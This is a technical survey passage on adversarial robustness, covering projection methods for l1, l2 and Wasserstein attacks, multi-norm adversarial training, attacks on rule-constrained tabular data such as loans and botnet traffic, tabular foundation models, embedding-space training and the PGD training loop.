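The threshold has to make the remaining sizes add up to $\epsilon$. To find it, the program sorts the sizes from largest to smallest. For each $j$, it calculates the threshold that would be right if only the $j$ largest sizes stayed above zero, by subtracting $\epsilon$ from their sum and dividing by $j$. The correct $j$ is the largest one for which the $j$-th size exceeds its threshold.

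For $\delta = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the candidate thresholds are 0.1 if one value stays nonzero, 0.2 if two do and about 0.17 if all three do. The second value, 0.3, exceeds its threshold of 0.2, but the third, 0.1, does not exceed 0.17, so $\eta = 0.2$ and the projection is $(0.4, 0.1, 0)$. Halving every value would also bring the change into the ball, at $(0.3, 0.15, 0.05)$, but that point is 0.34 from $\delta$, while the projection is 0.30 away. The projection also sets small values to exactly zero, so $\ell_1$ attacks tend to leave most of an image unchanged.

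Sorting $d$ values takes on the order of $d \log d$ operations, and faster methods exist. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (Perez, Ament and colleagues, 2020) reports projecting a vector of 10 million values in 8 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so the projection should take very little time compared with computing the gradient of a large network.

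### Matching the gradient step to the norm

Each norm also has its own best step. If the loss were linear, the best step of size $\alpha$ would be the one that raises the loss most among all steps of that size, and this depends on how one measures size. For a gradient of $(3, -4, 0)$ the steps are:

| Norm | Rule | Step |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | sign of the gradient | $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$ |
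| $\ell_2$ | gradient divided by its length | $(0.6\alpha, -0.8\alpha, 0)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | only the value with the largest gradient | $(0, -\alpha, 0)$ |

None of these steps depends on the overall size of the gradient. Maini, Wong and Kolter note in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the gradient at an unaltered image is usually too small for a plain gradient step to make much progress.

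The $\ell_1$ step is inefficient because it changes one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh's (2019) SLIDE attack therefore changes a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. On CIFAR-10 the share is 1%, or 31 values. Maini and colleagues instead draw the number of values at random from 5 to 20. They also skip any value that has reached the edge of the pixel range, because the attack could otherwise keep selecting it without changing the image.

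### Keeping pixel values valid

An altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. These limits define a box, and the attacker's allowed set is the part of the ball that lies inside it.

With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the ball and the box of valid pixel values each restrict every pixel separately, so a pixel's allowed values are the overlap of two ranges. For example, a pixel at 250 on the 8-bit scale with $\epsilon = 8$ may take values from 242 to 255. Clipping to the ball and then to the box gives the nearest allowed value for every pixel, so the projection is exact.

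With an $\ell_2$ limit, rescaling and then clipping only approximates the exact projection. Suppose the original values are $(0.9, 0.5)$, the proposed change is $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. Rescaling shrinks the change to $(0.15, 0.2)$, and clipping the first value at 1 reduces its change to 0.1. The resulting change has length 0.22, while the exact projection is about $(0.1, 0.23)$, with length 0.25. The error is usually small, because an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than 0.01, so few values reach 0 or 1.

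The error is much larger with an $\ell_1$ limit, where Croce and Hein use $\epsilon = 12$ and single values often move by most of their range. For $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$, the same proposed change of $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, projecting onto the ball gives a change of $(0.4, 0.1, 0)$, and the image becomes $(1.3, 0.6, 0.5)$. Clipping then produces $(1.0, 0.6, 0.5)$. The first value has moved by only 0.1, so the total change is 0.2, although the limit allows 0.5.

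The exact projection takes the box into account before it calculates the threshold. Let $u$ be the proposed image and let $\gamma_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has left in the direction of its change. The size of the projected change to pixel $i$ is

$$w_i = \max\big(0,\ \min(|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\ \gamma_i)\big)$$

If these sizes add up to at most $\epsilon$ when $\lambda = 0$, then $\lambda$ is 0. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the number that makes them add up to $\epsilon$. In the example, the room is $(0.1, 0.5, 0.5)$. At $\lambda = 0$ the sizes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, the whole budget. So $\lambda$ is 0, and the projected image is $(1.0, 0.8, 0.6)$.

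With a tighter budget of 0.3, the threshold rises to $\lambda = 0.1$ and the exact result is $(1.0, 0.7, 0.5)$. Projecting onto the ball first and then clipping gives $(1.0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which uses only 0.1 of the budget. Clipping first and then projecting onto the ball gives a change of about $(0.03, 0.23, 0.03)$, which uses the full 0.3 but does not reach the nearest allowed point.

Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection takes $O(d \log d)$ operations, the same order as projecting onto the $\ell_1$ ball alone. As $\lambda$ increases, the total size of the change falls piecewise linearly, with at most two kinks per pixel. The program sorts these $2d$ points, finds the two between which the total crosses $\epsilon$, and solves for $\lambda$ there. *Reconstructing Point Sets from Distance Distributions* (2018) credits Gupta and colleagues with an earlier related method, which extends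 the $\ell_1$ method to values with both a lower and an upper bound.

Projecting and then clipping keeps the attack inside the allowed set, because clipping only moves values back towards the original image. But in simulations by Croce and Hein, this approximation gave points well inside the ball when steps changed fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE's do, while the exact projection stayed on the surface.

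The box also changes the best step. Suppose the gradient at $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$ is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the budget is 0.5. The usual $\ell_1$ step applies the whole budget to the first value, which can rise by only 0.1, so a linear loss would rise by 0.3. A better step raises the first value by 0.1 and uses the remaining 0.4 on the second, which raises the loss by 1.1. In general, the best step moves values to the edge of the box in order of gradient size, largest first, until the budget runs out. A randomly chosen pixel value can move 0.5 on average, so the best step changes about 24 values when the budget is 12.

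### Effects of the $\ell_1$ correction on testing and training

Croce and Hein built an attack on these results, $\ell_1$-APGD, which starts by changing a fifth of all values, because taking the best linear step directly would change only 24 at a time and be slow. As the search goes on, it reduces that number based on how many values differ from the original in the best image found so far. It also adjusts its step size. A stronger version first searches in balls with three times and then twice the allowed radius, then projects the result onto the allowed set and continues from there.

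Croce and Hein retested published CIFAR-10 classifiers at $\epsilon = 12$ with an $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack that includes this attack. Two networks by Maini and colleagues, trained on several norms, fell from reported $\ell_1$ accuracies of 54.0% and 53.0% to 46.8% and 46.5%. Another multi-norm network fell from 55.0% to 51.9%. Two networks that used contrastive learning fell much further, from 81.2% to 15.1% and from 59.6% to 7.6%, though Croce and Hein had to retrain the first one themselves.

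The faulty projection explains only part of these drops. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection in two earlier attacks, the attacks became slightly stronger. Their own attack benefited more, but it also uses the adaptive steps. A pool of five older attacks, with more than twice the computation, reduced the same five networks to almost the same accuracies, including 15.1% and 6.9% for the contrastive ones. The original figures were therefore high largely because the testing was weak, and the new attack's main advantage is that it finds the weaknesses with less computation and no tuning.

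The effect on training was larger. In earlier work, Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_1$ PGD. It kept 69.1% accuracy against that attack but only 7.9% against the worst of several $\ell_1$ attacks. An attack that uses no gradients caused most of this drop, which suggests gradient masking.

Croce and Hein saw the same failure when they trained with ten steps of SLIDE. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and their stronger attack. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under the stronger attack dropped to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE remained high. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and researchers had mostly seen it with one-step attacks such as FGSM. Letting SLIDE change 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented it but left the network with only about 50% robust accuracy.

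Training with ten steps of $\ell_1$-APGD avoided the collapse and produced a network with 87.1% clean accuracy and 60.3% accuracy under the $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein hypothesise that SLIDE always changes a similar number of pixels, so that training with it never covers the rest of the allowed set. They did not train with the new attack using the old projection, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the gain came from projecting correctly.

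### Limiting how far brightness moves

Norm balls don't account for where pixels are. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in any of the three norms, although people would barely notice it. The Wasserstein distance (or earth mover's distance) treats an image as piles of brightness and measures the least work needed to turn one image into another. Moving 0.1 units of brightness by two pixels takes 0.2 units of work. In the attacks below, the limit on this work is $\epsilon$ times the total brightness of the image. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, the attacker can move 0.5% of the brightness by one pixel, or half as much by two pixels.

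Wong and colleagues introduced Wasserstein attacks in 2019. Their projection adds a smoothing term to make the calculation easier, and its result is only approximate. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them 0.5 apart, but the approximate method left them between 0.27 and 0.44 apart, depending on the amount of smoothing. With a radius of 1.0, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method reduced the distance to between 0.36 and 0.56. Inside PGD, this pull towards the original image cancels most of the progress from small gradient steps.

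Wu and colleagues replaced this method with an exact projection. They describe the attack by a table $\Pi$ whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. The entries cannot be negative, each row must add up to the original brightness of its pixel, and the total cost of transport must stay within the budget. The projection works as follows:

1. Choose a price $\lambda$ and subtract $\lambda$ times the transport distance from every entry of the table that the gradient step produced.
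2. Project each row onto the set of nonnegative values with the required sum, using a threshold much as for the $\ell_1$ ball.
3. Calculate the total transport cost. If it is over budget, raise $\lambda$, and if it is under, lower it.

Each round halves the interval that can contain the right Lagrange multiplier, and about 15 rounds were enough. A full table of how much brightness moves between each pair of pixels would have billions of entries for an ImageNet picture, so the attack lets brightness move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood and within the same colour channel.

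Wu and colleagues also tried the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. Each step finds the allowed table that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, then moves the current table part of the way towards it. Because the allowed set is convex and contains both tables, every table between them is also allowed. Each round of this calculation took a third to a half as long as a round of the exact projection.

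They tested all the attacks on one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, at $\epsilon = 0.005$:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, approximate projection, original smoothing | 85.7% |
| PGD, approximate projection, less smoothing | 65.6% |
| Frank-Wolfe, no projection | 3.7% |
| PGD, exact projection | 3.4% |

If anything, the comparison favours the older attack. Clipping pixels to the valid range reduces an image's total brightness, and the Wasserstein distance is defined only between images with equal totals. The new attacks instead end with a further projection that respects the pixel range, which weakens them. Without it, PGD with exact projection reduced accuracy to 0.2%. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to add this projection to the older attack, so they let it break the pixel limits. Frank-Wolfe does almost as well as exact PGD, so an attack's success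 seems to depend on being able to reach the whole allowed set, whether or not it projects.

They used Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training because it is faster. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 82.6% clean accuracy and 56.8% accuracy under the strongest of the three kinds of attack, compared with 81.7% and 41.2% for a network that Wong and colleagues had trained with the approximate projection. The comparison is not controlled, because the older network was trained with a changing and much larger nominal budget, between 0.01 and 0.38. On MNIST the older network showed the same pattern as SLIDE training, with 86.5% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$ under the attack used in its training and 0.6% under PGD with exact projection.

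### Training against several norms at once

If developers don't know which kind of change an attacker will use, they can train on the union of several norm balls, such as the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. For each image, the attacker can then use any change that lies in at least one of the balls. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, none of these three balls contains another, so training on only one would leave out some of the changes in the other two.

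Maini and colleagues trained networks on each norm alone and on all three together, with limits of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. They compared three ways of training against the union of the three allowed sets. The first two follow Tramèr and Boneh and run a separate PGD attack for each norm. "Average" trains on all the resulting images, while "worst case" trains only on the one with the highest loss.

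Their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack. At each step it calculates one gradient and makes three candidate changes, each using a different norm's step and projection. It continues from the candidate with the highest loss, so the attack can switch between balls. Projecting onto the union of the balls would instead keep the candidate nearest to the point being projected, whatever its loss.

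| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in all three balls. MSD has the highest accuracy in this column. Compared with training on $\ell_\infty$ alone, it triples accuracy on the union of the balls, but lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 2.7 points. Compared with $\ell_2$ training, it lowers clean accuracy by 9.1 points.

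These results may understate how well average and worst-case training can perform. In theory, worst-case training solves exactly the right problem, provided each PGD attack finds the true maximum, but Maini and colleagues found it hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings they tried for it gave more than 40% accuracy on the union, whereas about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. They also had to shrink the radius of the $\ell_2$ ball to 0.3 during training to get the best CIFAR-10 results from average and worst-case training.

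The ranking of the two older methods depends on the experiment. Maini and colleagues got 42.1% from worst-case training and 34.9% from average training on MNIST, the reverse of their CIFAR-10 order. In Tramèr and Boneh's own results, which Maini and colleagues reproduce, worst-case training was slightly ahead on both datasets. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger network, only two norms and smaller limits (4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 7.84 for $\ell_1$):

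| Training on CIFAR-10, smaller limits | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.1% |
| Average | 91.1% | 59.4% |
| Worst case | 91.2% | 61.1% |
| MSD | 92.0% | 63.2% |

Training on both norms lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 to 4.6 points, about as much as training on either norm alone. At these limits, most of the loss therefore comes from adversarial training itself rather than from adding a second norm. The robust accuracy figures are probably too high, because this comparison used fewer attacks and no random restarts. Maini and colleagues' MNIST network scored 65.2% on the union under the same weaker testing, but 58.4% in their full tests.

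Even the full tests probably overestimated accuracy. The MSD network's published accuracy on the union was 47.0%, but Croce and Hein later measured only 46.5% on $\ell_1$ changes alone, and accuracy on a union cannot exceed accuracy on any of its parts. Clean accuracy differed slightly between the two tests, so they may not have used exactly the same network or images, but the true union accuracy is unlikely to be above 46.5%.

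*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's multi-norm training method with a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, under two sets of limits. One set has an $\ell_\infty$ limit of only 2/255, and the other has an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Maini and colleagues.

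Norm balls may also be a reasonable starting point for defending against changes that no norm describes well. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including semantic ones, which alter properties such as colour or orientation. It starts with a CIFAR-10 network already robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes. Further training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks. Training on most of the semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones.

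## Projecting when inputs must obey rules: tables, network traffic and text

A small change to an image almost always leaves a valid image. A small change to a row in a table may leave a record that cannot exist, because the values in a row often depend on each other. If a bank lends an amount $L$ at a monthly interest rate $R$ over $T$ months, the monthly instalment has to be

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

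A loan record that breaks this formula is useless to an attacker, since the bank's software can reject it without running the classifier. The allowed set therefore contains only the records in the norm ball that obey the rules of the domain. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues wrote down such rules for data on loans, network traffic, malware and web addresses in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021). The rules fix which features an attacker can change, the range and type of each feature, and relations between features, such as the instalment formula.

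### How a norm projection produces an impossible loan

A loan of \$10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of \$332.14. Suppose the classifier receives the amount divided by 40,000 and the instalment divided by 1,500, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.05. A gradient step would change the two scaled values by $(-0.06, +0.08)$. This change has length 0.1, so the norm projection halves it to $(-0.03, +0.04)$.

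The record now describes a loan of \$8,800 with an instalment of \$392.14. At the same rate and term, the instalment on \$8,800 is \$292.29, so no such loan exists. A repair step recalculates the instalment from the loan amount, rate and term.

Repair produces a possible record, but not always the nearest one, so it is not a projection in the usual sense. With the rate and term fixed, the possible loan nearest to the broken record is about \$10,122 with an instalment of \$336, and the repaired record is further away. Repair can even undo the attack. The gradient step raised the instalment by \$60, but the repaired instalment is \$40 below the original. If the loss were linear, with its gradient pointing along the proposed change, the repaired record would have a slightly lower loss than the unaltered loan.

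Repair can also move a record outside the ball. If the attack lowers only the amount, by the full 0.05 (\$2,000), repair then lowers the instalment by \$66, which raises the total change to 0.067.

An exact projection would avoid both problems, but it is rarely practical. If the attacker can also change the rate or the term, the possible loans form a curved surface, so the allowed set is no longer convex. The nearest point may then not be unique, and no sorting method finds it.

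### A penalty in the attack's loss

Simonetto and colleagues' constrained PGD (C-PGD) makes the attack itself prefer possible records. It converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule $a = b$ the penalty is $|a - b|$, and for $a \le b$ it is $\max(0, a - b)$. If a record must obey both of two rules, their penalties add up, and if it must obey only one of them, the smaller penalty counts. The attack then looks for

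$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta)\Big]$$

In the loan example, the broken record would incur a penalty for the roughly \$100 gap between its instalment and the correct one. C-PGD's gradient includes only convex penalties. A repair function handles the other rules after each step. The norm projection comes last, so it can break a rule that the repair has just restored.

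Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks for two datasets. LCLD contains loans from the company Lending Club, and the classifier predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. CTU-13 contains network traffic, some of it from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The table gives the share of records for which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | LCLD: obeys the rules | LCLD: fools the classifier | LCLD: both | CTU-13: both |
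|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

C-PGD fails when there are many rules. CTU-13 has 360 relations between features, and each adds a term to the loss. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting gradients.

The network itself was not robust, as shown by MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that uses the classifier's output probabilities but no gradients. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best satisfy three goals: a wrong label, a small change and no broken rules. For every botnet example, it found a valid record that fooled the network. Testing with gradient attacks alone would have made the network look perfectly secure.

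### Repair after the norm projection

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, kept the penalty but reversed the order of the two corrections. Their attack, CAPGD, projects onto the norm ball first and repairs the record afterwards. With $G$ for the loss minus the penalties, $\Pi$ for the norm projection and $R$ for the repair, each step is

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta^t\,\nabla G(x^t)\big)$$

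$$x^{t+1} = R\Big(\Pi\big(x^t + \alpha(z^{t+1} - x^t) + (1-\alpha)(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

The first line is an ordinary projected gradient step. The second combines it with the previous movement, with $\alpha = 0.75$, so that the attack does not change direction abruptly. (The formula in the paper's main text has $x^{t+1}$ in the last term, which would be circular, but its algorithm has $x^{t-1}$.) The step size $\eta^t$ starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls. The attack runs from both the original record and a random point in the ball, because one starting point may lead only to impossible records.

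The repair recalculates only features that equal a formula in the other features, such as the instalment. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version of the work, that this avoids circular repairs, in which fixing one rule breaks another. The penalty alone handles rules such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts". Because the repair comes last, the result can lie outside the norm ball, and the attack then fails on that record.

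How much repair helps the attack depends on the rules. On LCLD, a network called TabNet had an accuracy of 30.4% under attack without repair at each step, and 6.3% with it. On data about phishing addresses and hospital patients, removing the repair made almost no difference, but removing the adaptive step size weakened the attack considerably. On CTU-13, the full attack never fooled any of five networks, although MoEvA2 reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

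Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy report that CAPGD is far stronger than C-PGD. On LCLD, a network called RLN kept its full 68.3% accuracy under C-PGD but only 0.2% under CAPGD. The earlier version of the work found the opposite for the same kind of network and data, with 1.9% under C-PGD and 26.5% under CAPGD. The ranking of the two attacks seems to depend a good deal on how they are implemented. A sensible test runs both a gradient attack and a search. Their CAA attack does this by running CAPGD first, then MoEvA2 on the records that CAPGD could not alter successfully.

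### A solver that moves finished examples

A third approach runs the attack without the rules, then uses a constraint solver to move the result into the permitted region. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, using rules learned from data. Their program starts with a very large list of candidate rules and deletes every rule that at least one real record breaks. It learned 5,330 rules for a network intrusion dataset and 1,995 for a phishing website dataset.

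Up to 82% of the examples PGD produced broke these rules. For each example that did, the solver searched for new values for the features that satisfied the fewest rules and kept the rest fixed. It could change at most 20% of the features, or about two of the ten or eleven in each dataset.

The solver may find no permitted record within its budget, as happened with about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data, or it may find one that no longer fools the classifier, because its search does not use the classifier's loss. Enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%, and Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that rules make classifiers more robust. However, they count every example that the solver could not fix as correctly classified, so a better solver could have lowered the accuracy.

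Their results support this doubt. They also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature for the prediction at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the solver could fix nearly all of those. PGD changes many features slightly, which breaks many rules at once.

Simonetto and colleagues paired plain PGD with a commercial solver, and the attack never succeeded. On LCLD, the solver found a permitted record within the norm limit for only 2.4% of the loans, and none of these fooled the classifier. On CTU-13, it found one for every botnet record, but the classifier labelled them all correctly. MoEvA2's results on the same networks show that permitted records that fool the classifier existed in nearly every case. The solver searched for a permitted record close to the PGD example, but a permitted record may be classified correctly even when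 it is close to an impossible one that fools the classifier.

Enforcing the rules at every step can also fail. When Sheatsley and colleagues tried it, the permitted records sometimes formed small, separate groups around the original, and the attack could not move from one group to another.

The learned rules may also be too strict. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of real test records in the intrusion data and 0.45% in the phishing data broke at least one rule. An attacker could use such records, but the solver would never produce them.

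### Retraining on examples that obey the rules

Simonetto and colleagues also used their attacks to generate permitted adversarial records from the training data, added these records with correct labels and retrained each classifier. They then tested the classifiers against an attacker with a norm limit four times as large as the one used for training. The table gives the success rate of MoEvA2 before and after retraining on its own examples. A random forest is a classifier in which many decision trees vote, and it has no gradient for PGD to use.

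| Classifier | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | LCLD | 41.5% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | Phishing addresses | 31.9% | 22.1% |
| Random forest | Malware | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Protection ranges from almost complete to almost none, and depends as much on the type of classifier as on the data. It also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the LCLD network on the same number of C-PGD examples, made from the same loans, MoEvA2 still succeeded on 94.9% of records. Obeying the rules is evidently not enough to make an example useful for training. They report attack success for the retrained classifiers but not clean accuracy, so any loss of accuracy from retraining is unknown.

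They also tried adding rules instead of examples. For pairs of important features, they gave the classifier an extra input that is 1 when exactly one of the two is above its average and 0 otherwise. An attacker who changes either feature may then have to change the extra input to match. This reduced MoEvA2's success rate on the LCLD network to 80.4%, and adding retraining lowered it to about 77%. The defence may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the extra input is determined by the two features, so an attack with a suitable repair step could calculate it directly instead of searching for it.

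### Whether unrealistic examples are enough

Generating permitted examples takes more computation than running plain PGD, and someone has to write down the rules. Training on unrealistic examples might make both steps unnecessary. If the norm ball used in training is at least as large as the attacker's, it contains every permitted record the attacker could use, so a classifier that resists every change in the ball also resists the permitted ones. But PGD may find records that break the rules and miss the permitted record with the highest loss, and the classifier has to learn to handle inputs it will never receive.

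In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate than realistic ones, can protect models against realistic attacks. They found that it can, but only under specific conditions, in a study covering text classification, botnet detection and malware classification.

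Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues go further and call training on unconstrained examples "sufficient" for tabular data. They limited the change to each feature to 4/255 in training, but tested with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Changing all 63 features in the phishing data by 4/255 would give an $\ell_2$ size of only 0.12, so training allowed much smaller changes than the attack did. The training still helped a great deal in most cases.

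Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy later trained five networks on plain PGD examples and tested them with CAA. Each cell lists accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

| Network | LCLD, clean | LCLD, under attack | Phishing, clean | Phishing, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 94.4% → 95.2% | 10.8% → 56.2% |
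| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 92.5% → 93.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 93.3% → 94.3% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% |

The table reports accuracy only on the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or loans that borrowers will not repay, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made the models less accurate on the other class. A classifier that labelled every address as phishing would be useless but would score 100% in both phishing columns. TabTransformer and RLN gained over 60 points of robust accuracy on LCLD and lost no clean accuracy in the reported class, which would be remarkable for an image classifier. TabNet's 0.0% on LCLD means that it never predicted a bad loan. On the hospital data, its clean accuracy rose from 79.7% to 98.4%, which may mean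 that it raised many more false alarms.

These results also do not show that unrealistic examples are sufficient. VIME remained weak on LCLD, and neither paper trained the same networks on permitted examples for comparison. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) can support a broader comparison, with more than 200 models, seven defences and five use cases in finance, healthcare and security. It also includes models trained with added synthetic records.

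### Tabular foundation models

Some newer classifiers for tables need no training on the task. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, pretrained on many synthetic tables. To classify a new record, the model receives it with labelled records from the same table as context, and predicts the missing label without changing its weights.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both with CAA, again measuring accuracy on the class an attacker would want to disguise:

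| Model | LCLD, clean / attacked | Phishing, clean / attacked | Hospital data, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |

For comparison, an ordinarily trained STG network kept 52.6% on LCLD. Transfer attacks using examples made against VIME reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8% on LCLD, about as low as direct attacks did.

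These models offer the defender two things to adjust. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ as usual. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and changes the context $C$:

$$\min_{\delta_C}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y \mid C+\delta_C\big)\Big]$$

Djilani and colleagues search for the best $\delta_C$ indirectly, by splitting the context into parts and attacking one part at a time. The model uses the rest as its context during each attack, and the altered records are put back with their correct labels before the next part is attacked. They repeat this over several passes. Each attack starts from the clean version of a record, so the changes never accumulate beyond the limit.

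On LCLD this raised one model's accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning the weights helped much less. An adversarially trained STG network reached 81.5% on the same data. So the STG result in the earlier table, where adversarial training reduced robust accuracy to 12.1%, probably reflects how that network was trained rather than a general weakness of the design.

### Text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attack cannot change text in arbitrarily small steps. It can replace tokens and check that the sentence still makes sense, but searching through the possible replacements is slow, especially inside a training loop.

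Some methods avoid this search by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. Embeddings vary continuously, so the training program can run PGD on them within a norm ball, as it would on pixels.

An altered embedding usually matches no token, so no user could type it. Replacing it with the nearest token's embedding would often restore the original word and cancel the attack. Embedding-space training is therefore another case of training on unrealistic examples, and it relies on robustness to these changes carrying over to edits to real text.

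The training loss also needs a term for ordinary usefulness, weighted against the adversarial term. Without it, a model trained to decline harmful requests under every allowed change could reach a low loss by declining all requests. The extra term rewards normal answers to harmless requests or penalises departures from the original model's answers. Developers can measure how much usefulness the model loses by comparing its scores on general tests before and after training, and counting the harmless requests it declines only after training.

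## Running the attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training is ordinary training with an attack added before each update. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the training program processes each batch of images, or minibatch, as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images $x$ with their labels $y$.
2. For each image, draw a starting change $\delta$, with every value picked at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
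3. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at $x+\delta$. Add $\alpha$ times its sign to $\delta$, clip $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and clip $x+\delta$ to valid pixel values.
4. Repeat step 3 until it has run $K$ times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the final images, and update the parameters once.

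Step 5 treats the altered images as constants, which Danskin's theorem justifies when the attack finds the true maximum. The program then discards these images because the update has changed the network they were made for. Mądry and colleagues run the attack from only one starting point per image in each batch. They see no benefit in using several, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch (a full pass through the training set).

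### Steps, step size and starting point

The attack can move a pixel value by at most $K\alpha$. The 7 steps of size 2 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 cover at most 14, but the interval from $-8$ to $8$ is 16 wide, so a value that starts at $-8$ gets no further than 6 even if its gradient always points up. About one value in eight starts too far from the edge it is moving toward to reach it. On MNIST, 40 steps of size 0.01 cover at most 0.4 and the interval is 0.6 wide, so about a third of values start too far away. The shortfall probably matters little on CIFAR-10, since it is at most 2 and the start changes every epoch.

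"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used a stricter attack to test the finished networks at a range of radii, taking 100 steps of size $2.5\epsilon/100$, or 0.2 for $\epsilon = 8$. The steps add up to 20, enough to cross the whole interval and still move along its boundary.

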